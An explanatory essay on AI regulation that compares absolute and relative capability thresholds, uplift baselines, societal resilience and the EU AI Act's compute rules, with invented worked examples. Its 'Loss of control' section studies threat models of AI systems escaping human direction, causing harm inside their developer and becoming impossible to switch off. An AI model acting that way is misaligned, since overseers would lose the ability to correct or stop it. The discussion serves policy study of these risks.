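# Absolute and Relative Capability Thresholds in AI Regulation, and Whether Societal Resilience Can Replace Them

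## What a capability threshold can be measured against

A capability threshold is a level of ability in an AI model at which its developer takes on extra duties. These may include more testing, tighter security, limits on who may use the model, or a halt to its release. Regulators worry most about models that can help people make biological weapons or break into computer networks. The European Union's AI Act, the laws of three American states and the safety policies of most leading AI companies now include some form of threshold.

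An absolute threshold is a set level of dangerous ability that applies whatever other models can do. A relative threshold is set by comparison with the most capable existing models (the frontier), with tools that anyone can already get, or with the defences that would have to stop an attack. When a legislature adopts its rule, both kinds of threshold may cover exactly the same models. They begin to cover different ones as developers release stronger models, older abilities become free to download, and hospitals and banks repair their systems or fail to. Better defences could replace a fixed limit only if they enabled society to live with abilities that were once too dangerous to release.

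### Risk and its two stand-ins

What a regulator wants to limit is harm. A risk threshold does this directly, as a ceiling on how likely and how severe the harm may be. Aviation regulators work this way: the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites their limits on the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.) For deliberate misuse of AI, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm as a product:

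expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

AI's contribution is the difference between this product with AI and without it, added up over the various routes an attacker might take.

The formula is simple, but there are few good numbers to put into it. Even for cyberattacks, which are common enough to yield statistics, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide damage, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They found the evidence on biological attacks too thin to support any estimate. Aviation regulators have a long record of flights and failures to count, but nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

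So regulators and companies rely on what they can measure instead. A developer can test whether a model has a particular ability before anyone outside the company uses it, and a capability threshold is applied based on the result. In principle, the threshold still depends on a judgement about risk. A regulator decides how much harm to tolerate, works out which abilities would push the expected harm past that point, and writes those abilities into the rule. In practice, the first step is often skipped. Established risk management starts from an explicit method for deciding what is tolerable, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that AI developers mostly express acceptable risk through the capability thresholds themselves.

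Ability and harm can be quite loosely connected, because a skill does damage only when somebody uses it on somebody else. Under OpenAI's 2025 policy, a model reaches the "High" level for hacking if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful software flaws. Google DeepMind's threshold from the same year depends on whether the model's help would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's definition and fall short of DeepMind's.

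A compute threshold is even less directly tied to harm. It is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A regulator can know the figure before the model is finished, and larger training runs have generally produced more capable models. But better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less calculation, and many large models are harmless. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, adds that a developer can derive a small model from a large one at a fraction of the cost while keeping much of its behaviour, so models with identical abilities can fall under different rules. The Frontier Model Forum regards compute as at best a first filter for deciding which models to examine.

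### Uplift

Thresholds for biological weapons are usually based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with doing it without the model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2025) found that its members' policies had converged on a "non-expert uplift" threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. Crossing it calls for more assessment and stronger safeguards, but doesn't prove that a novice could produce a weapon, because they would still need a laboratory and materials.

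The most direct test is a simulation. Researchers set novices a sequence of steps that resembles the dangerous one, give only some of them the model, and compare success rates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes this method. Nobody has agreed how large a difference counts as "significant". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift itself is too poorly defined to measure. It recommends recording success at several points along the procedure, which at least shows where the model helped.

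A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline it is compared with. Among the policies the Forum collected, Anthropic's compared the model with online resources at their 2023 level, OpenAI's with the tools of 2021, and Amazon's with publicly available research and tools. In a hypothetical example, novices succeed 5 per cent of the time with the 2023 web, 25 per cent with AI models that anyone can now download, and 30 per cent with a new model. The new model gives 25 percentage points of uplift over the fixed 2023 baseline but only 5 over the current one.

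Uplift measured against a frozen baseline works like an absolute threshold, because no later release by anyone else can shrink the measured gain, whereas a current baseline makes the threshold relative. The Forum warns that a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in ability if each measured difference is small, and that a frozen one may become too inflexible as the surrounding risks change.

### Relative to what?

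The easiest threshold to state compares a model with the frontier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier AI if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks (standardised tests). An unchanged model can therefore drop out of the category as the best systems improve.

A relative threshold is attractive because it keeps the list of covered models short. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, April 2025) forecast how many models two kinds of compute threshold would cover. It projected that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the AI Act's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. For a threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far, its median forecast was 14 to 16 models a year, with hardly any growth. Maldonado favours a moving definition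 for a similar reason, to confine exceptional rules to a few exceptional models, but would base it on risky capabilities instead of compute.

Developers often compare a new model with an older one that they have already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on the relevant benchmarks, they conclude that it is also below the danger level. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. Although it resembles a frontier test, it is a low-effort way to check a model against a fixed threshold.

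Comparing a model with what is already available assesses its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with absolute risk, the total. Marginal risk is generally easier to assess, because evaluators can compare a model with a baseline, while catastrophes are too rare to yield reliable totals. The baseline might be unaided human performance, the state of the world in some past year, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. Several companies' policies treat a competitor's model as possible grounds for relaxing their own safeguards.

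The baseline that matters most is often an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a joint work of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, stresses that the developer can't recall such a model once it is released, and that users can remove its safeguards. Each open release therefore raises the baseline permanently. The framework treats a new model's added risk as minimal if the model only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. That is reasonable for one model, but over many models it produces what the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls "risk creep", where the total risk keeps growing although no single release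 adds enough to cross a threshold.

Finally, a capability threshold can be measured against current defences, or more broadly against societal resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm once a capability is widely available. Examples in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) include screening orders for synthetic DNA and having agreed procedures for responding to cyberattacks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes resilience as the capacity to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and checking whether they worked.

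Tse and colleagues build societal resilience into their threshold. A model crosses it when the exposure it creates exceeds what society can absorb. That exposure depends on the model's abilities, the people likely to misuse it and the settings in which it runs. The same model might therefore be acceptable in one country but not in another, or unacceptable now but acceptable in three years. Of all the relative tests, this one comes closest to measuring harm itself, but it is also the hardest to apply because resilience can't be measured directly. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes tracking resilience through measurable proxies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges current efforts to build it uneven and largely untested.

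### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

The right comparison depends on what the regulator fears. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. Someone who wants to know how fast AI is approaching human-level generality has a frontier target, and can watch the few systems that need the most money and hardware. A regulator worried that a model will help a novice hack the power grid or engineer smallpox has a fixed-capability target, because those harms do not become less severe when a better model comes out.

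Fixed levels of capability are hard to restrict because they spread. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. According to Toner, it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip. A regulator who watches only the largest systems will therefore lose track of an ability just as it becomes common. Toner concludes that policy should aim less at permanent restriction and more at using the "adaptation buffer", the time between an ability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. One can accept the distinction between fixed and frontier capability and still want a fixed limit, because even a temporary limit gains time.

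### One model under four tests

The following case is hypothetical. A company has built a model that can break into a mid-sized firm's network from start to finish as well as an expert could, and plans to sell access to the public online. Two competitors already sell stronger models. Three months ago, another developer released an open-weight model with the same hacking skill. Half of the country's mid-sized firms have automatic software repairs and round-the-clock monitoring, and the other half have neither.

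Before AI could hack, criminals made 10,000 serious attempts a year on these firms. 2 per cent succeeded, and each success cost $1 million, for yearly losses of $200 million. The open-weight model has raised attempts to 20,000 a year and the success rate to 5 per cent, bringing yearly losses to $1 billion. The new model would add 1,000 attempts a year at the same success rate, and so another $50 million in losses. The government has decided it can tolerate losses of $300 million a year.

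| Test | Question put to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Can it carry out an expert-level intrusion unaided? | Yes; duties apply |
| Relative to the frontier | Is it more capable than every model on sale? | No; duties do not apply |
| Relative to what is available | Does it add much to the harm that existing tools permit? | No, 5 per cent; duties do not apply |
| Relative to current defences | Would harm exceed what the country can tolerate? | Yes, $1.05 billion; duties apply |

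To apply an absolute threshold, a regulator needs only the model and a test. For hacking, Anterola and colleagues propose that duties begin once a model can complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network within a fixed computing budget. No model from before 2026 had completed the attack. Of the models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten runs and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six of ten.

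Such a regulator would pass a slightly weaker model that never finishes the last step, even though that model might do more damage in the hands of many patient criminals than the one that failed. The test result also doesn't depend on who gets access to the model, which can matter enormously. Using their own rough assumptions, Anterola and colleagues calculate that to keep the added harm from a model of Mythos Preview's level below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under open public access. They offer that number as an illustration, and it would change a lot with different inputs.

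The frontier test exempts the model because two others are better, so the regulator misses its hacking ability. A firm that loses $1 million to an intruder using the model loses the same amount whether the model ranks first or third. A looser definition of the frontier, such as "within a year of the best", might cover the model now but would exempt it later, even though its skills would be unchanged.

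The availability test correctly measures what this release would add, which is only $50 million. It does not count the $800 million that the open-weight model has already added, or the combined effect of later releases. Ten more releases of the same size would add $500 million in total, and each would pass the test. The figure of 1,000 extra attempts may also be too low. Tse and colleagues note that serving and adapting the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. A version that runs in a web browser could therefore reach criminals who found the free one impractical to use, unless the company's own monitoring kept them out.

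Unlike the earlier tests, the defence test counts the total harm, but that total depends more on the country than on the model. Blocking the release would reduce the yearly harm only from $1.05 billion to $1 billion, still far above the limit. If every firm were protected and 1 per cent of attempts still succeeded, the 21,000 attempts would cost $210 million, and the model could go on sale. But if the company planned to publish the weights, the regulator could not revoke that permission, even if firms later let their protection lapse.

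National averages also hide a weakness in the defence test, which is that attackers can concentrate on unprotected firms. If half of firms are protected and 1 per cent of attempts against them succeed, an average success rate of 5 per cent means that 9 per cent of attempts against the other half succeed. If attackers spread their attempts evenly, 945 of the 1,050 successful intrusions hit unprotected firms. But attackers have no reason to do that. If they all turned to the unprotected firms, 1,890 intrusions would succeed and the yearly harm would reach $1.89 billion, even though the country's defences had not changed.

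## Theoretical arguments about spread, delay and defence

Whether a country can protect its weaker firms in time depends on how quickly a dangerous ability reaches the people who would misuse it.

### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the spread of AI abilities by the falling cost of training. Money buys calculation, and calculation buys performance:

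performance = a(h(money spent on training))

Here the function *h* gives how much calculation a sum of money buys, which grows as chips improve. The function *a* gives the performance a developer gets from that calculation, which grows as algorithms improve. Between 2006 and 2021, the amount of calculation per dollar on AI chips doubled about every two years. Every nine months from 2012 to 2022, better algorithms halved the calculation needed to reach a standard image-recognition score. Training a program to label photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

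These improvements make a given level of performance cheaper, so more people can reach it (the access effect), and they let a given budget buy more performance (the performance effect). Suppose that a large developer, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist all want some ability X. After an early round of improvements, only the large developer can reach the performance that X requires. Later rounds let the company and eventually the hobbyist reach it, but by then the large developer has moved on, perhaps to a more dangerous ability Y. The biggest spenders therefore tend to reach each dangerous ability before everyone else.

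By the time the hobbyist has X, a threshold tied to the frontier no longer covers it, while an absolute threshold still does but applies to more and more people. Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, warn that absolute thresholds could one day apply to individual citizens, which they consider impractical and undesirable. They think relative thresholds would stay workable for longer, though only alongside other protections.

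The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from new algorithms. But the largest developers have raised their spending fastest and keep many of their advances secret, so their lead is longer than the model implies. The basic model also assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, which makes it overstate the lead, because one open release or one theft gives the hobbyist X at once. Leaders also lose their advantage where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and followers have had ample time to catch up.

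Biology may be an exception to the rule that the developers who spend the most reach new capabilities first. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. A specialised model that helped with weapons design might need similarly little compute.

An ability can also spread without anyone training a new model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the term "non-model gains" for improvements that don't change the underlying model, such as letting it calculate for longer or connecting it to better tools. In one of their examples, a small open-weight model matched larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini when its repeated attempts were combined in a new way. Once someone has developed such a method, others can copy it freely. A developer may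 therefore test a model honestly and find it below a threshold, only for outsiders to raise it above that threshold a few months later.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

The spread of an AI ability causes harm only if somebody uses the ability dangerously. Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five steps: developers create the ability, it becomes available, somebody uses it dangerously, an initial harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Most AI safety rules act on the first two steps. Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" to mean accepting those two steps as given and reducing the harm that follows.

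Societal resilience can reduce harm from AI in three ways. Avoidance makes dangerous use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage when it does. If terrorists used AI to attack a power grid, avoidance might include international agreements on tracking and prosecuting them. For defence, operators could use AI to find and repair flaws and could share warnings with one another. Remedies include backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. These measures don't change what any model can do. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* compares this with road safety, where deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing and cars were getting no slower.

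Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean the capacity to keep repeating a cycle of three steps, which are assessing the risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out and checking the results. Assessing the risks takes a good deal of information, including tests of models before release and reports of incidents afterwards. Carrying out the responses can fail even when everybody knows what to do, as when societies took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Some damage may also be permanent, and a society can't repair it by learning from it afterwards.

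The framework is useful for finding options but doesn't rank them. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well their example measures would work, so the case for relying on adaptation has to come from other sources.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer sets a deadline for this cycle. While an ability exists only in frontier models, defenders can see what attackers will soon be able to do. Toner suggests using the time to prepare, and much of this preparation involves no AI. It includes training infrastructure operators, building the best available models into defensive software, stockpiling protective equipment and expanding disease monitoring.

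Better forecasting lengthens the buffer by letting defenders start sooner, which is one reason Toner welcomes company trials of how far models help people make bioweapons. She judged that the buffer for novices making known pathogens had already begun, citing OpenAI's statement that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Developers can also lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release. According to Tse and colleagues, Z.AI did this with its open-weight model GLM-5.3, first letting vetted security partners examine it, then widening access, and finally publishing the weights.

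Toner acknowledges that the strategy might fail. Several new threats could arrive within a few years, or operators might find it extremely hard to overhaul their security. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer.

### Harm, defence and time

Versions of the harm formula (attempts × chance of success × damage per success) long predate modern AI. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), Willis, Morral and colleagues urged the US Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk as expected annual consequences. Most of the literature reviewed in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone* treats terrorism risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the same three factors to AI.

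Defence and remedy reduce an attack's chance of success and the damage it does. In an example with invented numbers, each successful attack costs $1 million, and both the number of attempts and the chance of success double with each level of AI ability. A set of defences halves both the chance of success and the damage. The government will tolerate harm of $100 million a year.

| Level of ability | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Yearly harm without defences | Yearly harm with defences |
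|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| 2 | 2,000 | 2% | $40 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 4,000 | 4% | $160 million | $40 million |
| 4 | 8,000 | 8% | $640 million | $160 million |

Without defences, harm becomes intolerable at level 3. The defences cut harm to a quarter, which offsets the fourfold increase from one level to the next and so raises the threshold to level 4. If the ability available to the public rose by a level each year, defenders would have to cut harm to a quarter again every year to keep up.

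Defences also take time to install. Suppose that level 3 appears at the frontier today and will be available to anyone in 12 months. Two groups of targets each face the attacks in the table. The first is software that updates itself. Its makers spend two months finding and fixing flaws, and the repairs reach 95 per cent of machines by the end of the third month. The second is control equipment in water plants, which operators replace at a steady rate over ten years.

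| | Software that updates itself | Equipment replaced over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Share protected after 12 months | 95% | 10% |
| Yearly harm at that point | $46 million | $148 million |
| Time until harm at level 3 would be tolerable | Under 3 months | 5 years |

A 12-month buffer is more than enough for the software. The equipment would need five years, because harm falls to $100 million only once operators have protected half of it, and replacing it all takes them ten years. If they replaced it all in two years, 12 months would be enough. Shortening the repair time can therefore reduce harm as much as a very long delay.

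A shorter delay still has some value. If level 3 reached the public six months later, attackers would have only level 2 during those months, and the water plants would avoid about $54 million in losses. The plants would still be far from safe when the delay ended.

Success against level 3 does not last either. If level 4 became public a year later and the software makers had added nothing new, their yearly losses would be $184 million, well over the limit.

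The sums treat attack and defence as independent, which is too simple. *The Adversarial Discount (2026)* models how each side's investment in AI affects the other's. It defines R as the ratio of the attacker's marginal effectiveness to the defender's, so an extra unit of investment helps defenders more than attackers when R is below 1. Before defenders deploy AI, attackers can gain only by making their attacks more potent. After that, attackers can also gain by degrading the defenders' AI tools, and this second gain grows with the amount defenders have invested. Investing in defence can therefore raise R and reduce the defenders' early advantage.

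A 2019 analysis by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe is more favourable to defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders (2025)* summarises it as finding that when both sides invest more, the extra investment tends to help attackers at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels. The two results need not conflict, since one concerns both sides increasing their spending together and the other concerns a small increase by either side. But together they make it unsafe to assume that each new round of defence will halve an attack's chance of success for the same spending as the last.

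### Whether better defences remove the need to measure

In the invented example, defences moved the threshold from level 3 to level 4. A regulator applying the new threshold would still have to find out which level a model had reached. Resilience changes where a fixed threshold should sit, but the threshold is still defined by a model's capability.

Tse and colleagues let their threshold move with societal resilience, but they still expect developers to test open-weight models rigorously. The relevant ability is whatever a well-resourced group could get from the model by retraining it, because one skilled team can remove the safeguards and republish the result for everyone else. Tse and colleagues therefore want a lower threshold for open-weight models than for models that a company keeps on its own servers.

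A threshold that moves with defences needs more measurement than a fixed one, because somebody has to measure the defences as well. Measuring defences is difficult even in principle. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* describes a tension within the idea of resilience between preserving a system and transforming it. A town that rehearsed running its water plant by hand and a town that replaced its plant's controllers could both claim to have become more resilient, and it is not obvious how to measure both on one scale.

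Some defences might work however capable the attacker's AI is, which would make measuring its ability less important. If every supplier of synthetic DNA refuses a dangerous order, better laboratory advice doesn't help a customer who has no other source. But a more capable model might help that customer disguise the order, so someone would still need to test whether the defence works at every level of AI ability. Other defences, such as backup generators, are worth having whatever the tests show, but that doesn't mean they are enough.

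A regulator can also measure a model without restricting it. For example, it could use a threshold to decide when to warn hospitals and software makers, and still allow the release. Much of the dispute over thresholds is about what should happen when a model crosses one.

The more serious difficulty is that measurements of capability are becoming less reliable. Because gains that don't come from the model itself can arrive after release, Goemans and colleagues call the absolute ceiling on a model's ability "an increasingly elusive target". They suggest asking what an actor with given resources could get out of the model in a given time. This is more practical, but the answer depends on guesses about the actor. If testers can't find a model's ceiling, a regulator can't be sure it is below any limit, even one raised to reflect better defences. Unreliable measurement therefore makes resilience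 more necessary as a backstop, but it also makes it harder to know how much resilience is enough.

### Nonproliferation, resilience first, or both

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for nonproliferation, which means governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and small rogue states. It proposes controls like those on materials for nuclear and chemical weapons. Governments would license and track advanced AI chips, and developers would protect model weights from theft and build in safeguards against malicious use.

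Hendrycks and colleagues' test for when to restrict a technology already takes defences into account. Under it, governments should let a technology spread if it helps defenders more than attackers. If it favours attackers, governments should restrict it when the harm could grow into a catastrophe, but the case for restriction is debatable when the harm would stay local. They think attackers have the advantage in both biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. A pathogen multiplies while scientists are still looking for a cure. Infrastructure operators may leave flaws unrepaired for years or decades because they can't shut the system down, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment depends on the old version. They accept that frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser is more resilient, so their argument is strongest for targets like water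 plants and much weaker for software of that kind.

Toner replies that the access effect will defeat such controls. She imagines that a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end by watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls on chips might limit who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of them, but they won't stop somebody from putting eight in a basement. However, Toner reports that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by only a year or two, which is close to her own position. Her uranium argument has little force against this more limited proposal.

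In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that resilience should come first. They object to "extraordinary" government intervention, which they identify by three features: it restricts activity before harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal processes of government through emergency powers or executive orders. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

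Kapoor and Narayanan expect the burden of keeping AI abilities scarce to escalate. Nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium provided a physical bottleneck. They see no equivalent in AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues think chips can serve as one. Because open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, a government that was serious about keeping an ability scarce would have to restrict open releases and even paid access to capable models. It might then need to license developers and control what researchers publish, and the next powerful technology would require the same controls. The protection would also be brittle, because one breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo it and leave society unprepared.

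Kapoor and Narayanan still see some use for delay. They place voluntary testing before release low on their scale of extraordinary measures, and say it could give defenders more time if done well. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) likewise favours a broad portfolio of defences in which resilience "must become central". "Resilience first" is therefore a view about priorities that leaves room for capability tests.

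The position has two weak points. First, resilience moves the expense from AI companies to schools, hospitals and utilities, which must pay or find somebody else who will. Second, Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain that governments have neglected resilience because it requires legislatures, agencies and thousands of private bodies to act together, while a restriction may need only an executive order. They respond that governments must get better at ordinary policymaking. That may be right, but it gives little reason to assume that the work will be finished within a buffer of a few months. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* points out that any theoretical advantage for defenders depends on organisations actually spending money on defence.

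Against biological attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues discuss cures, which come after an outbreak has begun. Kapoor and Narayanan would act earlier, by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and hiring trusted experts to look for gaps. These earlier barriers don't depend on developing a vaccine in time, but they must be extremely reliable. If an attack would kill 10 million people, for example, cutting its annual probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 would be a great achievement but would still leave 1,000 expected deaths a year. That much expected harm might justify keeping a fixed limit as well as the screening.

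Goemans and colleagues treat resilience as a complement to other rules. They would keep model testing and add oversight of the companies that make the models, the systems built around them, the AI agents that act for users, and the cloud services that run them. Resilience would deal with whatever harms these measures failed to prevent. *Beyond the Binary (2026)* similarly argues that preparation for open-weight models must "reinforce, not replace" efforts to govern them at source.

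One objection is that the underlying model still limits what better tools can achieve. Google's Big Sleep, a system that found a previously unknown software flaw, used a leading model, so perhaps regulators should concentrate on such models. Goemans and colleagues answer that as freely available models improve, more people can reach dangerous results, even if the best results still require a frontier model. This is a good reason to add other protections, but it doesn't justify ending model testing, and they don't suggest ending it.

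Almost everyone would agree that some mixture of restriction and resilience is best, but that doesn't settle how much to spend on resilience. The worked example suggests deciding this target by target. Another year of restriction would have done little for software whose makers could repair it in three months. For the water plants, restriction would reduce the losses while the operators caught up, but a short buffer would be enough only if replacement were faster.

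### Using frontier models for defence

The largest developers might use their best models to protect everyone against weaker ones. The performance effect could keep these developers ahead even as older abilities spread. Software security is the most promising case, because a frontier model could find a flaw before weaker models could exploit it.

Pilz and colleagues argue that this works only if the field doesn't favour attackers too heavily, the gap between the models is large enough, and the defender has permission to act. The gap is widest against individuals and much narrower against authoritarian states or large companies. It also shrinks as models approach the best possible performance, although a rich defender can then compensate by running many more copies. Effective cyberdefence might require access to sensitive networks and the power to change them without human approval, which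 is itself dangerous. Developers may not build such defences unless governments pay for them.

A lead in AI may not help defenders much when the hard part of defence is physical. *Small models, big threats (2026)* notes that, even for institutions with a large advantage in compute, producing a vaccine and distributing it to a population might be harder than making and releasing the pathogen would be for an attacker. In the worked example, a better model could shorten the two months that software makers spend looking for flaws, but it couldn't install new controllers in the water plants.

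Attackers can also make up for a weaker model by running it for longer. Goemans and colleagues report that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. An attacker can concentrate that extra computation on one valuable target, whereas a defender has to look for every flaw in every system. Toner thinks that frontier models can, in some cases, be used to defend to some extent against attacks that use weaker ones, and regards this as one way to use the buffer. This view seems about right for software but too optimistic for biology.

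### Loss of control

The arguments so far concern people who misuse AI. They apply less well to loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways that humans can no longer direct or stop. Toner leaves this danger out of her argument. She says that societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

Loss of control could also cause harm earlier than misuse. Terrorists and criminals usually can't misuse a model until they get access to it, and that delay gives defenders time to prepare. A model that escapes control could do harm inside the company that trained it, before anyone else has access. The performance effect gives society early warning of misuse, but with loss of control it means that the leading developer may face the danger without warning.

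Defenders also couldn't count on having a stronger model. Pilz and colleagues observe that if the most advanced models are hard to control, they are hard to use for defence. Careful developers who slowed down to make their models safe would lose some of their lead. Even if they never deployed an uncontrollable model, the access effect would eventually let somebody less careful build one. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. Loss of control can begin before a model is released, which is consistent with their view, but the access effect gives some reason to expect that spread will matter later.

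A society can also adapt only if it survives its mistakes. Governments learned from road deaths how to make driving safer because no single crash prevented them from trying again. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that one loss of control could be irreversible, and that nobody can safely run repeated tests of the later stages of AI improving AI.

A more gradual loss of control leaves more room to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues consider a society that hands over one important decision after another to AI until no human can oversee them. Governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles until the systems had proved trustworthy, require human approval and audits, and remove AI decision-makers that caused harm. But Hendrycks and colleagues expect dependence to deepen as people lose the skills to take over and the systems become harder to switch off. These measures would then become less effective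 as the need for them grew. Even a strict limit on public release would come too late to prevent a sudden loss of control, so any threshold would have to apply before the developer used the model internally.

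## Legal texts: fixed limits and definitions that move with the frontier

A few legal duties do apply before release. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, the largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. New York's law contains the same rule. Both states use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, rather than tests for dangerous abilities, to decide which models their laws cover. The European Union uses a threshold of 10^25.

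These numbers are absolute in form, but lawmakers chose them to identify the frontier models of the time. Maldonado traces the American figure to a 2023 executive order, issued when no model on the market had reached it. Grok 3 became the first to reach it in February 2025.

### The European Union's definition and its number

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", a class that includes any model with "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The definition depends only on the frontier, not on any particular weapons or hacking skill, so the standard rises whenever somebody releases a stronger model.

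Article 51 adds a fixed threshold by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, if the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. The criteria include the model's size, its training data and its kinds of input and output.

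A model can exceed the compute threshold without meeting the definition. Suppose a developer trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable. The presumption still covers the old model, but its developer can try to rebut it by showing that the model is inferior to the most advanced ones. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), this is difficult because the developer must supply the evidence and the Commission has wide discretion over which models count as the most advanced. Showing that safeguards have reduced the risk is not enough to rebut the presumption.

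A study prepared for the Commission, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes measuring high-impact capabilities directly. It would test models on a varied set of benchmarks and apply principal components analysis, which condenses the scores into a few numbers that capture most of the differences between models. Regulators could then see which models were close to the top. This would be better than inferring ability from compute, but it would still measure general ability, so a specialised model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at most other tasks might score too low to qualify.

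The Commission must amend the thresholds when necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

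The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the provision as it stood on 27 July 2026, still contains the old figure. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect that day, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Commission gained the power to fine model developers on 2 August, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). By the end of that month, it had sent its first formal requests for information, some about safety and security, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

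Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Maldonado notes that the Code narrows systemic risk to four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A frontier test therefore determines which models the law covers, and their developers have to look for these dangers.

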